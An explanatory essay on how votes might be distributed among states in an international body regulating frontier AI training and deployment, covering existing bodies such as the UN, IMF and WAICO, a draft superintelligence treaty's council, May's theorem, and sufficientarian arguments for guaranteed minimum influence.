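# Voting rules and minimum representation for states in international bodies governing frontier AI

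## What a voting rule settles, and who decides about frontier AI now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, was a frontier system that year but no longer is. A few companies in a few countries build such systems, but people almost everywhere can use them, profit from them, or be harmed when they fail or are misused. Scholars and governments have therefore proposed an international body to regulate how developers train and deploy frontier AI. Such a body would need a voting rule, which sets who can vote, how much each vote counts, and how many votes are needed to pass a decision.

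Existing international organisations differ widely in how they distribute voting power. In the General Assembly of the United Nations (UN), each member state has one vote, so Nauru's vote counts as much as India's. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes depend mostly on each state's financial quota, and the United States alone holds about a sixth of them. In the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto almost any substantive decision.

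One position on frontier AI is that every state should have an equal vote, whatever its population, wealth or AI capacity. A second is that every affected state should have enough influence, and that inequality above that minimum is acceptable or at least matters less. A third is that the leading AI states should have more weight than the others. The second and third are partly compatible, because a body could give the leading states extra votes and still guarantee the others a minimum. The others need such a guarantee mostly when votes are unequal.

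### What the body would decide

A regulator can act on training, deployment, or both. To train a frontier model, a developer runs a learning algorithm over a very large body of data, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces the model's weights, a huge file of numbers. Deployment means using those weights, whether the developer sells access to the public or runs the model on its own internal tasks. Regulating training allows action before a dangerous system exists, and regulators have few sites to monitor because few data centres hold enough chips. At deployment, testers can measure the finished system's abilities, but a rule that applies only then comes too late if a thief has already copied the weights or the developer has published them.

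*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, lists possible safeguards at each stage. They include training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before training or deployment, protection of the weights against theft, and monitoring once a model is in use.

The choice of stage also changes which states a vote binds. A limit on training binds the handful of states that host the large data centres, though all the other members vote on it too. A rule on deployment binds every state where people use the model, and most of those states could pass such a rule themselves without an international body. Ho and colleagues doubt that domestic rules would protect them, because users can reach AI products in other countries and the effects of accidents and misuse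 cross borders. An affected state is one whose people or institutions bear the effects of a decision, whether or not it hosts AI developers. If criminals use a foreign model to write code that shuts down a country's hospitals, that country is an affected state in the decision to release the model.

Among the functions that Ho and colleagues consider are safety standards, audits and licences, control over inputs such as chips and models, and wider access to the technology. A body that took on all of these would also need money and some means of enforcement. Its agenda would then hold at least seven kinds of decision:

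- Capability or compute limits: the members draw a line, either in tested abilities or in the amount of computation that a training run uses, above which special rules apply or training must stop.
- Approval of training runs: the body grants or refuses a licence for one particular run before it starts.
- Inspections: the members settle who may enter a data centre, read its records or test a model, and with how much notice.
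- Emergency halts: the body orders a developer to stop a run or withdraw a model at once.
- Penalties: the members decide what a developer or its host state loses for breaking a rule, such as money, access to chips or voting rights.
- Budget: the members decide who pays, and so how many inspectors and testers the body can employ.
- Sharing of benefits: the members decide which states get access to models, computing power or revenue, and on what terms.

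These decisions differ in how often they come up and how fast they need an answer. A budget returns every year or two, whereas an emergency halt may not be able to wait for a meeting. Compute limits need repeated revision. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Better algorithms account for part of that fall, so a capability that today takes a training run just above the limit will later take one below it. If the members cannot agree on a new limit, the old one stays in force and becomes looser every year, so a voting rule that makes decisions hard to pass isn't neutral between caution and speed.

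### The parts of a voting rule

The number of votes each state holds is one of six parts of a voting rule, and the other five can cancel its effect.

Membership comes before voting rules, because a state outside the body has no vote. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, classified fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions by their condition of entry: four were open to any state, four admitted states based on shared values, three were clubs, three were regional, and one selected members by capability.

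Many organisations have a smaller council as well as an assembly of all members, and the council often does the important work. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, all members meet in a yearly General Conference, but a 35-seat Board of Governors handles the findings of the agency's nuclear inspectors. A state can therefore have an equal vote in the assembly but no seat on the council that makes the urgent decisions.

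A voting rule also settles how votes are distributed. States can have equal votes, or they can have weighted votes, set by a criterion such as contribution or use. ITER, the international project to develop fusion energy, uses weighted voting. The European Union (EU) holds about 45 per cent of the votes and each other member about 10 per cent, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, a survey by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the arrival of advanced AI.

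The decision threshold is the share of votes needed to pass a decision, from a simple majority to unanimity. If a body has 30 members with one vote each and all of them vote, a simple majority takes 16 votes, a two-thirds majority 20 and unanimity all 30. The threshold also determines the size of the blocking minority, the smallest group of members able to stop a decision. Under the two-thirds rule, 11 states could block a decision in that body. Many organisations first try for consensus, in which the chair declares a text adopted if no member objects, and vote only when that fails.

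A veto lets a single member block a decision. Some rules give a veto to named states, as in the Security Council, while a unanimity rule gives one to every member. According to Forethought, ITER requires unanimity on many issues, and on those issues a member with 10 per cent of the votes can block what the member with 45 per cent wants.

Finally, not all decisions are binding. The General Assembly can set the UN's budget, but on most other matters it can only recommend, and a recommendation affects an AI developer only if the developer's government chooses to act on it. States tend to accept an equal vote more easily when the result isn't binding, so it is hard to judge how generous a voting rule is without knowing what effect the votes have.

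Eight further terms name ways to combine these parts, or standards by which to judge the result.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic votes | An equal number of votes for every member, before the weighted votes come on top | Each member gets 100 votes, plus one for every million dollars it pays in |
| Double majority | A rule that requires two majorities at once, for example of states and of weighted votes | Most EU laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, with 65 per cent of the population |
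| Chambered voting | A rule that groups states by interest and lets each group block a decision | Chip-making states, model-building states and all others sit in separate chambers, and a majority of any chamber can say no |
| Voting power | How often a member's vote changes the outcome, as distinct from how many votes it holds | Three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a decision needs 51; the second and third have equal power, since either can win with the first and neither can win without it |
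| Persistent minority | A group of members that loses again and again because the same others vote together | Six of ten members always vote alike on the sharing of benefits, and the other four lose every time |
| Sufficiency requirement | A demand that every affected state have at least a stated minimum of influence, with inequality above it allowed or less important | Every affected state must have a real chance to get a licence reviewed before training starts |
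| Floor | The minimum of seats, votes or blocking power by which a rule tries to meet a sufficiency requirement | No member holds less than half a per cent of the votes |
| Positional good | A good whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have | If every member's votes double, no member gains any influence |

A floor is a clause in a charter, and a sufficiency requirement is the moral or political demand behind it. A charter can contain a floor and still fail to meet the demand, for instance if the floor is half a per cent of the votes and that share never changes an outcome.

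### Who decides now

The company that builds a frontier model currently decides whether to train it. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on a book about global AI governance, observes that a few private firms make many of the important decisions: what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. He thinks states still have power because they control markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. Some governments have used that control across borders. Ho and colleagues mention the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands use to keep certain AI chips and chipmaking machines from China. These three governments thereby limit what developers in China can train, without a vote by any wider membership.

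Existing international governance of AI is, in Chesterman's words, "overwhelmingly non-binding", and it is the work of relatively few states. The best-known evidence of this narrow participation is a count in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. The seven were the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and of the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. The advisory body counted states by their own endorsement of these texts, not by the participation of the EU or the African Union, and it excluded purely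 regional initiatives.

The count measures whether a state took part, not how much influence it had, so a state that signed a summit declaration on the last day counts the same as the state that wrote it. The finding that only seven states took part in all seven initiatives also needs some caution, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement that only the seven members could sign. The figure of 118 states that took part in none does not have this problem, because signing any one of the seven texts would have taken a state off that list.

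The 2024 count is still the one used. In October 2026 Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the advisory body, relied on it more loosely, as "fully a hundred" absent states. A count that included newer bodies would be lower, if only because some of the absent states have since joined the organisation that China founded in 2026.

#### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The UN responded to the gap by creating two bodies for all its members, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) set their terms. The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts, not as delegates of their governments, and assess the evidence on what AI can do and the consequences. In its preliminary report (2026), which covers capabilities, risks, opportunities and impacts, the panel promises to weigh empirical evidence without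 undue optimism or pessimism. In the Dialogue, governments and others discuss such findings and compare their policies.

Neither body can license a training run or stop one. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of the resolution, excludes military AI from the remit of both. The panel resembles the "Commission on Frontier AI" that Ho and colleagues had outlined, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a precedent. They kept that commission separate from the organisation that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The distribution of votes becomes a serious matter in the second kind of organisation.

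#### WAICO

The newest intergovernmental body for AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding Agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that the signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

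More states followed. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that tracks standardisation in China, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (where it places Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. By 12 August China's foreign minister spoke of 38 founding states, according to *Intellectual Majority*, a column by Anna Sytnik in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Many of them had yet to complete ratification. No member of the G7 or the EU has joined, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out, so China is a member but the United States, the other leading AI state, is not.

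WAICO has two permanent organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Sytnik, who worked from the text that Russia's foreign ministry published, reports that every member has one vote in the Council. Before the Agreement was signed, Guey and colleagues gave WAICO one point out of five for formal machinery because it had no public rules on who decides or who pays. The Agreement now sets out who decides and, in part, who pays.

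Under Article 7 of the Agreement, as Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains it, the Council meets in plenary with a quorum of two-thirds of the members and seeks consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass the decision. With the original 29 members, the quorum is 20, and two-thirds of those, rounded up to 14 states, could decide for the whole organisation despite being slightly fewer than half its members. Magliveras puts the number at 13, which would be enough if one of the 20 abstained and the Council treated an abstaining member as not voting. SESEC describes membership as open to any state. With 38 members, the quorum rises to 26 and the number of votes needed to 18, still less than half the membership. If all 38 attend and vote, a decision takes 26 votes and any 13 states can block it. China has one vote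 in each case and no veto.

China's influence may not be equally modest. Sytnik argues that equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the Agreement's depositary, which means it keeps the treaty and records who has joined. Members must consider regional balance when they choose a chair and staff the Secretariat, but the Agreement does not require rotation. It also does not provide for a standing body of independent scientific experts or cap what a single donor may give. These points concern the Agreement's text, as there is hardly any conduct to assess yet.

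WAICO's equal vote also covers a limited range of subjects. Its functions include common technical standards, interoperability and support for open-source AI, according to the RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states. SESEC also lists training for developing countries and a service that matches AI suppliers with countries that want AI. The organisation deals only with civilian AI, and its members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. None of these provisions gives it the power to limit, license or halt the training of a frontier model. WAICO is therefore weak evidence that powerful states would accept an equal vote in a body that had that power.

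#### Binding power over training

No international body today has a system for permitting or forbidding frontier AI training. The UN Security Council could arguably order a halt if it found that a training run threatened international peace, but the United States and China, which host the leading developers, can each veto such an order.

Two legal instruments come closer than the rest. The Council of Europe's (2024) convention on AI is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets up no authority to approve training runs. The EU's AI Act goes further, because it binds companies directly. Guey and colleagues give it the only full score for formal machinery among their fifteen cases. Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have duties under the Act wherever they train the models, and the duties are heavier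 for models trained with very large amounts of computation. But a developer that stays out of the European market largely escapes these duties. Only the 27 member states and the European Parliament voted on the Act, so the countries where most frontier developers have their headquarters had no say.

Meanwhile the two leading AI states, the United States and China, have begun to talk directly, in a dialogue where the other 191 UN members have no vote. The Business Times describes the dialogue, announced in late September 2026, as a pragmatic attempt at guardrails.

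Finland, Norway and more than 20 other states have called for an international agency for AI, but the call has no legal force. Before an agency could refuse a licence, its backers would have to negotiate a charter that settles each of the six parts above and persuade at least the states that host the data centres to sign it.

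## The case for one state, one vote

Many governments would come to negotiations over a frontier AI body with the UN General Assembly's equal vote in mind. Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each member one vote in the Assembly. The legal basis for this rule is sovereign equality, which Article 2 lists first among the UN's principles. It means that all states have the same legal standing. Each governs its own territory, and none has legal authority over another. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel compared states with people in 1758, writing that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom.

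Sovereign equality doesn't by itself require equal votes. The UN Charter affirms sovereign equality but also gives five states a veto in the Security Council, and every other member accepted that when it joined. A sovereign state can agree to hold fewer votes than its neighbour, so defenders of equal votes need a further argument. They can start from the fact that, without a treaty, no state may tell another what to train in its own data centres. A state that joins a regulator with majority voting gives up that protection, because the others can now bind it against its will. Since every member gives up the same legal right, they can argue, each should get the same share in the joint decision that replaces it. Critics can reply that a limit on training would burden the United States heavily and Nauru hardly at all. Defenders can answer that the vote is meant to replace the legal right, whatever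 its market value, though this may not satisfy a government with a large AI industry.

### What developing countries have asked for

The best-organised support for equality among states comes from developing countries. The Group of 77 is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks at the UN together with China. Its *Ministerial Declaration* of September 2025 reaffirmed "equality among States" as a principle of international relations. A month later the Non-Aligned Movement (2025), whose membership largely overlaps with the Group's, recommitted itself to sovereign equality.

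The Group has been more specific on AI, but in five statements between March 2025 and July 2026 it never explicitly asked for an equal vote. It came closest during the negotiations over the UN's scientific panel. The Group of 77 (2025) wanted government representatives to form the panel's plenary and member states to elect its bureau, with independent scientists in working groups below and fair geographical representation at every level. The Group told the negotiators that it "strongly rejects" a selection committee. The General Assembly gave the panel no plenary of governments, which had been the Group's main structural demand, but the Group still joined the consensus. At the adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) warned other delegations not to read its flexibility as willingness to give up its core priorities, the first of which was help with capacity-building.

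The later statements are about states' voice in AI governance. Before the first Global Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to the outcome. At a preparatory session in May, the Group of 77 (2026) called for a "strong and effective voice" for developing countries in AI norms, standards and regulation, and for member states to remain central to decision-making. It added that voluntary approaches alone cannot deal with systemic risks. In Geneva in July, the Group of 77 (2026) argued that AI governance will fail if only the most technologically capable countries shape it. The South Centre, in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), also objected to decisions by "a handful of large economies".

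The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI at the UN's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, by the chair's count. The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected that developing countries receive standards they had little part in shaping. Secretary-General Guterres went further than the Group had and said, in the newspaper's paraphrase, that developing nations should have an equal voice on AI.

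A "strong and effective voice" could equally mean an equal vote or a guaranteed minimum, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that the Group would want one state, one vote in a frontier AI regulator. The Group would certainly gain from the rule. A two-thirds majority of the UN's 193 members is 129, so the Group could pass any decision on its own if it stayed united. That would be hard for a coalition that includes both Chad and the United Arab Emirates.

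In these statements, the Group also invokes sovereignty to argue that AI governance should respect national "policy space" and support, "rather than constrain", each country's path of development. A government could cite that principle to demand an equal vote in a regulator or, equally, to refuse any regulator with the power to forbid a training run.

### Why equality might matter

One argument for giving states equal votes is that it publicly recognises them as equals. The philosopher Thomas Christiano has argued that citizens who disagree about justice need a way to decide that everyone can see treats them as equals, and that equal votes provide it. Giving some people less say would publicly imply that their judgement or interests count for less. Christiano wrote about citizens, so applying his argument to states is an inference, but people may see a charter that ranks their country below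 others as a judgement on themselves. In countries whose rules a colonial power used to write, this is more than a matter of pride. The argument also has some force where equal votes would not change the outcome, because the public ranking is itself an insult.

One state, one vote also protects small states. Large states can withhold chips, close their markets or threaten sanctions to get what they want, while a small state has little leverage besides its vote. If the leading AI states could write a compute limit on their own, they could set it just above the size of their existing models, keep using those models, and shut newcomers out in the name of safety. If they needed the votes of 97 governments, they would have to offer the others something in return, such as access to the existing models.

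In August 2025, on the day it created the AI panel, the General Assembly also passed a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The tally was 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, and the United States cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A weighted rule that gave the United States a large enough share would have let it block the resolution. But the resolution was routine and non-binding, and the defeat did the United States very little harm.

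Equal votes also spare the founders an argument over weights. A frontier AI body could weight votes by population, economic output, computing capacity, financial contribution, number of users or exposure to harm. India would come first by population and the United States by computing capacity, and there is no agreed way to measure exposure to harm. Each government would favour the formula that gave it the most votes. Weights based on AI capacity would also go out of date quickly, and the members about to lose votes would have to approve the revision. With equal votes, the distribution changes only when a state joins or leaves.

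Some defenders argue more modestly that an equal vote is a reliable way to give every state enough of a say. On that view, another rule with the same result would also be acceptable.

### May's theorem

There is also a mathematical argument. In 1952 the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. Each voter backs option A, backs option B or abstains, and the rule must turn every possible combination of votes into a win for A, a win for B or a tie. May's other conditions are:

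- Anonymity: only the number of votes on each side matters, so if two voters swap ballots the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, so the rule favours neither option.
- Positive responsiveness: if A is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards A while nobody else changes, A wins.

The UN's 193 members can illustrate the proof. Suppose 96 states vote for A, 96 vote for B and one abstains. If every state that voted switches sides, the result must reverse, by neutrality. But each side still has 96 votes, so the result must also stay the same, by anonymity. Only a tie stays the same when reversed, so the result is a tie. If the abstaining state then votes for A, A wins 97 to 96, by positive responsiveness, and further votes for A can only keep it ahead. The same reasoning works for B and for any other number of votes, so the side with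 more votes always wins.

A veto or a weighted vote breaks anonymity. At the IMF, for example, the result could change if Nauru and the United States swapped ballots. A two-thirds threshold breaks neutrality, because a proposal with 60 per cent support fails and the existing rule stays in place with only 40 per cent. The theorem therefore supports simple majorities but not the two-thirds rule that WAICO uses as a fallback, even though WAICO's members have equal votes.

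May assumed anonymity, the condition that voters should count alike, without proving it. Someone who thinks the United States and China should have more weight can reject that condition without making a logical mistake.

More important, May's theorem takes the list of voters as given. If the list consists of 193 states, each state gets one vote. If it consists of all the people on Earth, each person gets one, and a majority of people can outvote a majority of states. Both rules meet May's conditions. Bayer, in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, proposes equal representation for states, companies, researchers and civil society, and a simple majority vote among those four groups would also meet the conditions.

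Giving each state one vote would avoid disputes over weights, but founders would still have to agree on which governments to count as states. The EU counts as one member at ITER, while its states have 27 votes in the UN General Assembly. Yugoslavia had one vote there, and its successor states have six. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and has more people than 135 of the UN's members, but it has no vote at the UN.

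Neutrality may also be unsuitable for a body that regulates dangerous technology. In a vote on whether to halt a training run, a neutral rule favours neither "stop" nor "continue". Anyone who believes that continuing by mistake could be catastrophic, while stopping by mistake would only be expensive, has a reason to prefer a rule that favours stopping.

Finally, the theorem applies only to choices between two options. Suppose three states choose between a halt to frontier training, a licensing system and purely national rules. The first state prefers them in that order. The second prefers licences, then national rules, then a halt. The third prefers national rules, then a halt, then licences, perhaps because it expects rivals to run the licensing office. A halt now beats licences by two votes to one, licences beat national rules by two to one, and national rules beat a halt by two to one.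 Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result, even when every state has one vote.

### Equal votes on a council

A published draft treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, contains one of the more detailed voting rules proposed for international AI governance. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with a Conference of the Parties, where every party would have one vote. The Conference would meet at least once a year. A 15-member Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General would handle the rest.

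Five Council seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with a fair spread across regions, and replaces half of them each year. Every Council member has one vote and none has a veto. Members try for consensus first and vote if they haven't reached it after 24 hours.

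| Decision | Who decides | Votes needed if all 15 Council members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a challenge inspection, meaning a check on a suspected breach | Executive Council | Majority: 8 |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Executive Council | Two-thirds: 10 |
| Other Council decisions | Executive Council | Majority: 8 |
| Urgent changes to compute limits, the size of regulated chip clusters or the scope of banned research | Director-General alone for 30 days, then the Executive Council | Majority: 8, to keep the change in force |
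| Overall policy, budget, Council elections, changes to the treaty's annexes | Conference of the Parties | Not a Council vote; a majority of the parties is the quorum, but the article on the agency sets no threshold |

States on the Council have real equality in voting. The five permanent members have a third of the votes and need three others to pass anything when all members vote. They can't block the choice of a Director-General by themselves, because the ten elected members have exactly the ten votes required. The quorum is also ten, so if only ten members attend, six states could decide a substantive matter.

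An equal vote on the Council does not help a state without a seat. If all 193 UN members joined, 178 of them would have no seat at any given time. The 188 states without a permanent seat would compete for five vacancies a year, and if they took strict turns, each would serve two years in about 38. Over that cycle, a permanent member would cast almost 19 times as many Council votes as any other state, even though each Council member has one vote. The assumption of strict turns is also optimistic. The Security Council fills its ten elected seats on the same two-year pattern, and more than 50 UN members have never held one.

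States outside the Council keep their vote in the Conference, where they have real powers to help choose the ten elected members and set the budget. But the Conference can revise the annexes only on the Council's recommendation, and it has no vote on whether inspectors enter a particular data centre. The draft divides the work much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. A government that wants one state, one vote in a frontier AI regulator should therefore ask which organ the rule would apply to.

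### Equal states, unequal persons

The main objection to giving each state one vote is that people in small states get more voting weight than people in large ones. Nauru has about 12,000 people and India 1.4 billion, so a resident of Nauru would have roughly 121,000 times the voting weight of a resident of India.

The figures below add up the UN's population estimates for mid-2023, starting from the smallest member state. The estimates come from *World Population Prospects 2024*, which was still the UN Population Division's flagship report in September 2026. The shares are of the world's population of 8.09 billion, which includes people in territories that aren't UN members.

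| Group of UN members | What it could do if all 193 voted | People | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 65 | Block any decision that needs two-thirds | 76 million | 0.9% |
| Smallest 97 | Pass any decision by simple majority | 278 million | 3.4% |
| Smallest 129 | Pass any decision by two-thirds | 703 million | 8.7% |
| Largest 7 | Neither pass nor block anything on their own | 4.17 billion | 51.6% |

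Under one state, one vote, states with 3.4 per cent of the world's people could outvote states with nearly all the rest by simple majority. A two-thirds threshold raises that share only to 8.7 per cent, and it lets states with less than 1 per cent block any decision.

These are limits on what the rule allows, not forecasts. The 97 smallest members include Israel and Libya, Norway and Belarus, and Singapore and Tuvalu, and they have little in common apart from size. Actual majorities tend to include some large countries. Even without China, the Group of 77 has two-thirds of the UN's members and more than half of the world's people. Still, the objection is about entitlement, so it doesn't depend on how often the worst case happens. The Group of 77 has called any approach that excludes "the majority of the world's population" unacceptable. By that standard, giving each state an equal vote is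 acceptable only as long as the small states don't vote together.

Defenders reply that a state represents a people, and that a people has claims beyond those of its individual members. Icelanders share a language, a legal system and institutions, but in a worldwide electorate they would be 0.005 per cent of the voters and could protect none of these. AI makes this a practical concern, because models learn mostly from text in a few languages, and the Group of 77 fears that this will erode linguistic diversity. If such harms fall on peoples, a voting rule that counts only persons does not account for them.

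But states don't correspond to peoples. India's nearly 70 million Tamil speakers outnumber the combined population of the 60 smallest UN members, yet they have no vote of their own in the General Assembly. If peoples deserve equal votes, giving one to each existing state is a poor way to distribute them.

The objection also doesn't by itself justify weighting votes by population, because governments would still cast the votes. If China had 1.4 billion votes, its government would cast them all, and the people of China, who can't remove that government in a competitive election, would have no more control over it than before. Under such weighting, the seven governments in the last row of the table could bind the other 186. Someone who cares about the equality of persons has better reason to support an elected world assembly, which no government is likely to accept soon, or a double majority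 of states and of population.

The other reply is that small states need the vote for protection. Large states can look after themselves by other means, so the voting rule should favour small ones, as the US Senate does by giving Wyoming as many seats as California. This argument has considerable force, but it assumes that small states can use their votes freely and don't end up as a persistent minority, which a later section examines. Even if that assumption holds, the need for protection is a much stronger reason to let weak states stop a decision that would harm them than to let states with 3.4 per cent of the world's people impose binding rules on everyone else. A state can have the power to stop a harmful decision, alone or with a few others, without having as many votes as China.

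## The case for guaranteeing every affected state enough influence

The demand that every affected state have enough influence applies a general view called sufficientarianism, which began as a view about money. In 1987 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it doesn't matter morally whether one person has less money than another, as long as everyone has enough.

Sufficientarians usually combine two claims. The positive thesis is that it is morally valuable for everyone to reach a certain threshold. The negative thesis is that inequality above the threshold does not matter. Some find the negative thesis too strong and replace it with the shift thesis, that inequality above the threshold matters less, or for different reasons.

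Suppose that every member of a frontier AI body had enough influence over licences, but the United States had twenty times as many votes as Kenya. Someone who accepted the negative thesis would not object to the difference. Someone who accepted only the shift thesis could still ask why the United States had the extra votes, but would think this less urgent than the case of a state that the other members could ignore.

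*Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) describes the core of the view as a rule of priority that counts benefits below the threshold for more than benefits above it. The priority can be absolute, so that no gain above the threshold can outweigh a gain below it, or it can be limited, so that other considerations sometimes outweigh it. Absolute priority would be hard to accept in AI regulation, because it would forbid the body to give the United States one extra vote in return for access to every American data centre if that vote left a single small member slightly short of its minimum.

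A weighted priority can also make exceptions for states that fall short through their own fault or choice. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, for example, a state that is two years behind with its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless circumstances beyond its control prevent it from paying.

Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary, because a state just below it would have a strong claim to more influence while a state just above it would have a weak claim or none. Timmer replies that many other theories of justice also rank some benefits above others, so the problem isn't unique to sufficientarianism. This is a fair reply to rival philosophers, but it doesn't help a charter's drafters choose a threshold.

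### Equal shares and two kinds of minimum

The political theorist Adrian Blau applies the distinction between equality and sufficiency to democratic politics. He puts each kind of claim in a standard form, where P is whoever receives the good and X is the good.

| Kind of claim | Blau's form | Example for states |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | All Ps should have the same amount of X | Every member has one vote |
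| Absolute minimum | All Ps should have at least F amount of X, where F does not depend on what others have | Every member has at least 10 votes |
| Relative minimum | All Ps should have at least H amount of X, where H depends on what others have | Every member has at least half the average number of votes |

Blau counts only the absolute minimum as sufficientarian, and coins the word "relativarian" for the relative one. The difference can matter a great deal for votes. Suppose a body has ten members, of which eight hold 10 votes each and two hold 60 each. The average is 20, so all ten meet both minimums in the table. If the two large members double their votes to 120 each, the average rises to 32. The other eight still meet the absolute minimum with their 10 votes, but half the average is now 16, so they fall below the relative one. A fixed number of votes is therefore a weak guarantee of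 influence. An absolute minimum works better for things that other states can't dilute, such as a right to read the risk assessment before the members vote on a licence.

Blau also distinguishes the claim that everyone should have something from the claim that everyone should have the same amount. Guterres made the first claim when he said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and a body with weighted votes could satisfy it.

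This distinction weakens Christiano's argument that equal votes publicly recognise citizens as equals. Blau points out that Christiano's examples often involve people whom society shuts out completely. These people have less say than others and also too little, so we can't tell from the examples which of these makes their treatment wrong. A fair test needs people who all have some say, but not an equal one. Blau says that he criticises first-past-the-post elections for violating some principles of political equality, but hasn't suffered a deep loss of self-respect.

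The UN's count of 118 states missing from AI governance has the same ambiguity. Those states had both less influence than the G7 and, by almost any standard, too little. Their absence is a good reason to include them in a new body, but it doesn't show whether they need an equal vote or a guaranteed minimum.

Egalitarians need a minimum too, because if equality were all that mattered, a body in which no state had any influence would be as good as one in which all of them had plenty. Blau discusses an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which two speakers in a debate can have either 50 and 60 minutes or two minutes each. Two minutes is too short to discuss anything complicated. Forty minutes each would give both sides a decent hearing, and the debate would lose little. Blau concludes that egalitarians should say how little of a good they would accept for the sake of equality. An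 equal vote in an assembly whose resolutions no developer has to follow may also give states too little influence.

### Having enough of a say

In *Having enough of a say*, the philosophers Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) ask whether citizens need equal votes at all. They compare Political Equality, which holds that everyone should have an equal say, with Political Sufficiency, which holds that everyone should have enough of a say. Both principles condemn dictatorship and the exclusion of women or Black citizens from voting, so these injustices don't favor equality over sufficiency. They then argue that sufficiency also supports "one person, one vote".

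Bengtson and Nielsen's main premise is that political influence is a positional good, like educational qualifications. A master's degree is worth more in a job market where everyone else has a bachelor's degree than in one where everyone else has a doctorate. In the same way, a person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else has a vote, but has the least influence if everyone else has two. In their clearest example, two selfish people vote on how to divide a cake. If A has more votes than B, A decides everything, and B is no better off with 49 per cent of the votes than with 1 per cent. Bengtson and Nielsen infer that unequal influence necessarily leaves someone with too little.

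They add that other goods can't make up for a person having too little say, even if that person has more than enough well-being. If the same holds for states, a regulator could not compensate a powerless member by giving it free access to models or training its civil servants, however useful these might be.

Many departures from equality look less serious than the cake example. In an electorate of five million, suppose that one random citizen gets two votes and everyone else gets one. It is hard to believe that the other 4,999,999 people now have too little say, so Political Sufficiency seems to allow something that Political Equality forbids. Bengtson and Nielsen answer with the Conditional Argument, which aims to show that if equality justifies "one person, one vote", sufficiency does so too:

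1. The demand for equal votes rests on some deeper reason. Voting might protect people's interests, let them govern themselves, or let them relate to one another as equals.
2. The extra vote either makes a relevant difference to that deeper reason or it doesn't.
3. If it makes no relevant difference, because one vote among millions protects hardly any interests, the rule violates neither principle.
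4. If it does make a relevant difference, it also lowers the value of everyone else's vote, because influence is positional. The others then have too little say, and the rule violates both principles.
5. Whenever the extra vote violates equality, therefore, it violates sufficiency as well.

The Conditional Argument's conclusion depends on its condition. *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline* (2022) argues that the reasons behind the most prominent views on democratic inclusion cannot robustly justify "one person, one vote". If this is right, equality doesn't justify equal votes either, so the Conditional Argument gives them no support.

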